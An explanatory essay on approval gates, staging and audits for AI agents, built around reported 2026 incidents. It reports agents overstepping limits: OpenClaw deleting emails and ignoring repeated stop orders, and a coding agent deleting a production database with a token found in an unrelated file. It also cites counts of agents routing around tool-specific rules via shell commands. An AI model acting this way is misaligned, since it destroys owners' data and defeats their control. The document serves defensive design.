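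The new request takes much longer to read than the old one. That is reasonable when the script would permanently erase 340 contracts, but not on a Friday when it would only remove temporary files. A standing rule could let the script run without a request on those Fridays, so the longer request would appear only when the script was about to erase something the rule did not cover. She might also notice the request more easily if it appeared rarely.

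Before the "erase" option becomes available, the software could ask her which of the clients are still active. The evidence that such questions help is too weak to justify one on every request, but it takes little effort to try one before a permanent deletion and measure whether it prevents mistakes. The request should also show what happens if she does not reply. For a permanent deletion, the contracts should stay where they are.

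## How to enforce, limit and test approvals

The 340 contracts are safe only if something other than the agent can stop it from erasing them. The office manager could tell the agent "never erase contracts without asking me", and it would probably comply most of the time. But the model receives her instruction as text, along with everything else it reads, and no software blocks the deletion if the model loses the instruction or doesn't follow it. Both failures happened in early 2026, to people who knew far more about AI agents than most owners do.

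### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue is Director of Alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her home computer, to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

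Her real inbox was much larger. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the window fills up, the software replaces older text with a shorter summary. This step, called compaction, loses detail, and here it lost Yue's instruction to wait, so the agent began deleting messages.

In a screenshot that Willison describes, Yue asks the agent at 6:00 pm what it is doing, then tells it to stop three times, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent continued, and she could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and killed its processes. One command in the screenshot covered only messages older than 15 February that were not on a list to keep, so headlines about a wiped inbox may overstate the loss.

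Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that the agent later offered to record Yue's request as a permanent rule, in a file that survives compaction. That would address this failure, but the rule would still be text that the model could disregard. Readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop" message. If they were right, her orders to stop may have failed because each contained other words, and an emergency stop should not depend on wording.

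### PocketOS's production database

Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customers. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one those firms depend on, along with the backups. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds.

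The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it came across a credential that did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk that holds a database) on Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems. To do this, it used a token, which works as a password for software, that it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also allowed the deletion of volumes. The agent sent a single delete command to Railway's API, the interface that programs use, and the API carried it out without requiring confirmation.

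When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. It also quoted a rule against destructive commands that it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a model can give a convincing reason that is not the real one. The quotation does suggest that the rule was still available to the model, so compaction was probably not the cause. The rule mentioned only commands for git, a program that tracks versions of code, and did not strictly cover a database volume.

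Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of agents misusing files. The model had ignored an instruction in 38 of them, and an instruction had dropped out of its context in 28. Some reports involved both. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it can't follow one that is no longer in its context.

### What PocketOS got back

Reports differ on what PocketOS lost, mainly because the early ones relied on Crane's first post. He wrote it a little over 30 hours after the deletion, when he had restored a three-month-old backup and Railway could not tell him whether it could recover anything newer. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes his 27 April announcement that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, adds that the customer had "all their data"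 back. Hoodline (2026) reports that Railway told ABC News its engineers had used off-site disaster backups.

The recovery is therefore well established, although the claim that nothing was missing comes from Railway. The data was restored too late to help that Saturday, when customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

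Railway already had a safeguard against this kind of mistake, but not in its API. Railway (2025) had announced in August 2025 that customers could restore a volume for 48 hours after deleting it through the dashboard, the web page where people manage their systems. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, a customer, antjanlaban (2026), asked for help in *Postgress volume lost* after deleting the wrong production volume through the API, apparently without an agent's involvement. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

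After PocketOS's loss, Railway extended the 48-hour window to the API, citing the agent's deletion (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). Railway also delayed the deletion of backups. Crane and Abdelwahab still disagree about tokens. Crane writes that every Railway token has unlimited power. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds but concedes that the broadest kind was the easiest to create. Railway promised to make the choice clearer.

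Railway's announced changes do not include the confirmation step Crane wanted, which an agent could not complete by itself. A delay is easier to add because existing programs continue to work, but with a delay alone, the deletion goes ahead unless the owner notices and objects, so her silence counts as agreement. If an agent deletes a volume at four on a Friday afternoon, the data are permanently lost at four on Sunday, before an office that closes for the weekend reopens.

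### The approval loop, step by step

Lukyanenko's System Guardian is meant to be a gate, because it stops an action that lacks the owner's consent. For the contracts, a working gate could follow these steps:

1. The agent proposes a call to erase the contracts, and the gate holds it. The agent has no password or token for the archive, so it cannot run the call itself.
2. The gate checks the call against the owner's standing rules. In the order proposed by Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, it blocks whatever a rule forbids, then runs whatever a rule allows, and leaves the rest for a person.
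3. The gate works out what the call would change and writes the approval request from its own records.
4. It computes a fingerprint of the action from the text of the script and the list of 340 files.
5. The office manager answers through a channel that the agent cannot use, such as an app on her phone.
6. Just before acting, the gate computes the fingerprint again. If it matches, the gate runs the stored call once. If it does not, the approval lapses and the gate sends a new request.
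7. If nobody answers by the deadline, the contracts stay, and the gate tells the agent that it has no approval.

An approval gate has to apply where the action takes effect. A gate that covered only a tool named "delete database" would not have saved PocketOS, because the agent sent an ordinary web request with a token it had found. Zhong and colleagues count 77 reports in which agents used shell commands to get around rules that applied only to other tools. In 52 reports, a filter checked a command's text and missed its effect. A filter that blocks "rm", the usual command for deleting files, also has to block "unlink", "find -delete", a Python function and many other ways to delete them.

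Yan built a gate as a proxy, a program between the agent and its tools that forwards, blocks or holds each call. It sends a call to the user if no rule applies or if it cannot confidently classify the tool. An agent with a stray token and another route to the data could still bypass the gate, so the archive's credentials should be out of the agent's reach. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, by Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) at the company SuperAgentX AI, proposes a similar component that is separate from the agent's reasoning. This component returns a decision along with obligations, such as getting a person's approval or writing an audit record. Both designs show how to build a gate, but not how well one resists attack. The best evidence of that is still the test by Hossain and colleagues, in which a gate stopped most of the unauthorised actions.

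The fingerprint in step 4 is what programmers call a hash, a short string computed from some data. If the data change, the hash changes too, so an edited "tidy_archive" would no longer match the one the office manager approved. The gate should run the stored call itself, because an agent that only receives "approved" might run something slightly different. The fingerprint should cover only what her answer depended on. If it also included the time each file was last opened, trivial changes would cancel good approvals and bring her more requests.

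In YoloFS, the filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built for agents, a single approval from the user covers only the access that is waiting, and the agent can't approve its own requests. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses the access. A gate could instead keep the request open while the agent does other work, which suits an action that will still be useful the next day. The gate should then check the facts again, because the folder may have changed by the time the owner answers. Neither refusing nor waiting suits an emergency, so the owner needs a standing rule for emergencies.

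Yue's experience adds the requirement that there be a way to stop the agent without relying on the model to read a message. A gate can do this by withdrawing all the agent's access at once, so that any commands the model still writes will not run.

### When a request is worth making

Holding every action for approval would bring back the 300 requests a day. On safety grounds, a request is worth making if it prevents more loss than it causes. Let *p* be the chance that the proposed action is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, and *d* the chance that the reviewer refuses a wrong action. Let *f* be the chance that she refuses a good action, *B* the loss from that refusal, and *c* the loss from asking, which is mostly her time.

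If the software never asks, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, some wrong acts still get past her, she blocks some good ones, and each request takes time. The expected cost is then *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fB* + *c*. Subtracting this from *pL* gives the value of asking, so the software should ask if

*p·d·L* − (1 − *p*)·*f·B* − *c* > 0

Suppose 1% of acts are wrong, blocking a good one costs $10, and asking costs $0.50. With the bare prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the share of wrong acts blocked (*d*) is 0.45 and the share of good acts blocked (*f*) is 0.083. If a wrong deletion would cost $5,000, asking saves an average of $22.50 − $0.82 − $0.50, or about $21 per request. If a wrong file label would cost $5 to fix, asking loses an average of about $1.30. Asking breaks even when a wrong act would cost about $294.

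The figure of 0.45 is probably too high for ordinary work, because half of the requests in that experiment were bad and people miss more when bad items are rare. Anthropic's testers, who met a dangerous command among routine ones, refused it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. With the other numbers unchanged, the value of asking is:

| Loss if a wrong act goes ahead | Reviewer refuses 45% of wrong acts | 13.6% | 5% |
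|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | +$21.18 | +$5.48 | +$1.18 |
| $500 | +$0.93 | −$0.64 | −$1.07 |
| $5 | −$1.30 | −$1.31 | −$1.32 |

The software should ask about the $5,000 deletion even if the reviewer is very inattentive, since she needs to refuse only about 2.6% of wrong deletions for asking to be worthwhile. Whether it should ask about a $500 act depends on how attentive she is. The formula can also help choose between screens. The consequence screen in the same experiment raised *d* to 0.758 and *f* to 0.142, and people took about twice as long over it, so *c* would be about $1. On those numbers, it is a better choice than the bare prompt once the possible loss exceeds about $350.

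The formula treats each request separately, but an extra request may make the reviewer less attentive to the next one, so counting only the seconds she spends understates the burden of asking. The estimate of *p* should not come from the agent, which may be confidently wrong. Huang and Zhou suggest a coarser method that needs no probabilities, in which the designer sorts actions by whether anyone can reverse them and how much damage they could do.

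An owner may also want a say in acts that the formula would allow without asking her. She has a right to decide what happens to the photograph with her late father's caption, even though it has no price. She can write a rule that the software must always ask her about such things.

Zhou and colleagues treat confirmation as a problem of saving time. Their participants preferred checks during a task to a single check at the end. Frequent checks interrupt the person, while rare ones let an early mistake spoil many later steps, which the agent then has to redo. In a simplified version of this trade-off, each step takes *t* seconds and has a small chance *p* of going wrong, and each check takes *c* seconds. Total time is lowest with a check about every √(2*c*/*pt*) steps. For ten-second steps that go wrong 2% of the time and 20-second checks, this is about one check every 14 steps.

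This approach is better than the loss formula for long tasks in which the agent can repair its mistakes, because it accounts for how errors spread from one step to the next. It does not naturally cover permanent deletion, since redoing the step does not bring the file back. An agent could use checkpoints for most of a plan and still ask before the step that permanently deletes something.

### Staging and undo

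If the owner can reverse a deletion, *L* falls from the value of the data to the cost of restoring them. Suppose the $5,000 deletion would take $50 of someone's time to undo and the owner is sure to notice it. Asking her first then loses about $1.10, so the software should make the deletion reversible and go ahead without asking.

YoloFS, by Zhong and colleagues, does this by staging, which means holding an agent's changes apart from the real files until the user commits them. The agent cannot commit them itself, but it sees the disk as if its changes had already been made. YoloFS keeps new and changed files in a separate store, along with a map that links each file name to a staged file, an original file or nothing. When the agent deletes a report, the map marks the report as absent, but the original stays on the disk. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, renamed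 or deleted, and can commit or discard the changes.

YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what the command changed. If the agent notices something wrong, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. The log keeps the abandoned attempt, so the user can still find out what happened.

Zhong and colleagues tested whether agents use this information. They wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code went ahead with the damage in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks without being told to look for it. In the remaining three, it accepted the changes as normal. For example, it saw that a deployment script had deleted a source folder and assumed this was part of deployment. The original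 files were still safe because the changes were only staged.

No human reviewers took part, so it is unknown whether a person would have rejected those three sets of changes. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made missing files easier to notice. An owner can still rubber-stamp 300 staged changes at once by committing them without reading the list. But staging does give her a list of actual effects to read, whereas a prompt to approve "python3 setup.py" shows her only a command.

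On 112 routine tasks, such as copying a file or searching a folder, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. It had to wait for the user an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. These counts probably leave out time spent on the final review. A script answered the requests and chose "don't ask again" whenever it could. Without YoloFS, OpenAI's coding agent Codex also averaged 0.4 and completed every task. However, in the tasks with hidden damage, Codex asked for permission to leave its sandbox and showed the user a command that gave no hint of the harm.

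### Harm that undo cannot repair

Staging cannot undo an agent's disclosures. Zhong and colleagues found that secrets had leaked in 17% of the cases with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Among the reports in which they could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% involved an irreversible loss, either total or partial.

YoloFS asks the user before an agent opens a file outside the project folder, unless she has already made a rule about that file. Suppose the agent runs a build command, and a malicious component tries to read the key that lets the user log in to other computers. YoloFS pauses the component and shows her which file it is trying to read. She can refuse once or permanently. The request concerns one file and one kind of access, so she can answer it without understanding the build command.

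YoloFS probably would not have saved PocketOS, because it stages only changes to files on the user's own machine and the deletion happened on Railway's servers. If the token was outside the project folder, YoloFS would have asked before the agent read it, but by default it lets agents read files inside the folder freely. A data-management AI that works with cloud storage would also need staging from each storage provider, and Railway's 48-hour window is a simple form of that.

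Undo also fails when other people act on a change before the owner reverses it. If an agent wrongly merges two customer records and a clerk ships an order to the wrong address, restoring the records does not bring the parcel back. Staging would hide the wrong record from the clerk until the owner committed it, but it would hide correct updates until then too. And because undo works by keeping data, a firm legally required to erase a file must also erase the copy kept for undo.

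### Planted test requests

An organisation can measure *d* in the formula by planting requests that the reviewer ought to refuse. It can't get this value from an approval log. The gate generates a realistic request for a harmful act, shows it among the real ones and records the reviewer's answer. If she approves it, the gate doesn't run the act and tells her straight away that she should have refused.

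A small number of planted requests gives only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer refuses them. If a reviewer refuses 9 out of 20, the estimate is 45%, but the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 66%. With 45 out of 100, it narrows to about 36% to 55%. A firm that plants one request each working day would need several months to reach 100 with one reviewer. Pooling the results of several reviewers would be faster, but the pooled figure might hide one who approves everything.

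Airports have long used this method. Threat Image Projection software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. Planted targets may also improve performance. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, gave volunteers short retraining periods with many targets and full feedback. Afterwards the volunteers were better at finding rare targets, even without feedback. This evidence again comes from images, not approval requests.

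Anthropic's swapped command was a planted test of the approval prompt. Each tester encountered only one such command, so the study does not show whether regular tests would keep reviewers alert. Regular tests could also do harm if a reviewer began to assume that every strange request was a test and approved one to see what happened. Planted requests should therefore look like real ones, and reviewers should treat every request as real.

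An owner who supervises her own AI should know that it will sometimes test her. Secret tests would regularly give her false information about her data, which is hard to reconcile with keeping her "fully informed". She can agree to testing in advance without knowing which requests are tests.

### Caps and second approvers

If attention falls as requests accumulate, an organisation could limit how many each reviewer answers. With a cap of 30 a day, a reviewer would spend about 17 minutes on them at the median pace for fuller requests. The gate would put the most dangerous actions first, and hold requests over the cap until the next day or send them to someone else. It should not approve these automatically, because an attacker could then get an action approved by filling the queue.

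The evidence for caps is indirect. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but that may partly reflect which testers got that far. Any particular cap is a guess until a firm runs a direct test, which would assign reviewers to different caps at random and compare how often they approve planted unsafe requests.

A second approver seems a natural safeguard for permanent deletions and disclosures. If two approvers each refuse 45% of wrong acts and their mistakes are independent, together they refuse about 70% (1 − 0.55²). They also refuse about 16% of good acts, up from 8.3% with one approver, and use twice as much time. For the $5,000 deletion, a second approver would raise the value of asking from about $21 to $32.

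That calculation assumes that people err independently, and two people reading the same misleading request do not. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, had people monitor a simulated flight alone or in pairs, with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. The pairs were just as likely as the individuals to follow its wrong directions and to miss events it failed to report. Anthropic's testers likewise added very little to its AI reviewer.

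The second approver should therefore know something that the first does not. For the contracts, the office manager could judge whether the clients are still active, and a database administrator could confirm that another copy exists. Neither could then assume that the other had already done their check. A person who runs the AI alone may have no second approver. She could set the gate to show her the same request again the next morning, though she might repeat her mistake.

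### Checking approvals afterwards

A later audit catches what earlier controls missed, at least where someone can still reverse the act. Each month an auditor could take a random sample of approved acts and find out what happened to the data. The auditor should not know who approved each act, but should have more information than the reviewer had, such as the full history of the files. The hidden defect in *Looks Fine to Me* showed that inspecting the finished work is not enough. The log in YoloFS would help because it records every access the software asked about or refused, and each change the user made to the rules.

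If an audit of *n* sampled approvals finds no errors, the true error rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as about 3/*n*. An owner who wants to be confident that fewer than 1% of her approvals are wrong therefore needs an error-free sample of about 300 approvals. Permanent acts should make up a larger share of the sample, although the audit can't undo them and can only prevent later mistakes.

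The owner can combine audits and planted tests to estimate how often the agent's proposals are wrong. If an auditor finds that 0.6% of approved acts were mistakes, and the reviewer refuses 45% of bad requests and 8.3% of good ones in planted tests, then about 1% of all the agent's proposals were wrong. The owner can use that figure as *p* when she decides what the software should ask her about, and recalculate it after each update to the agent.
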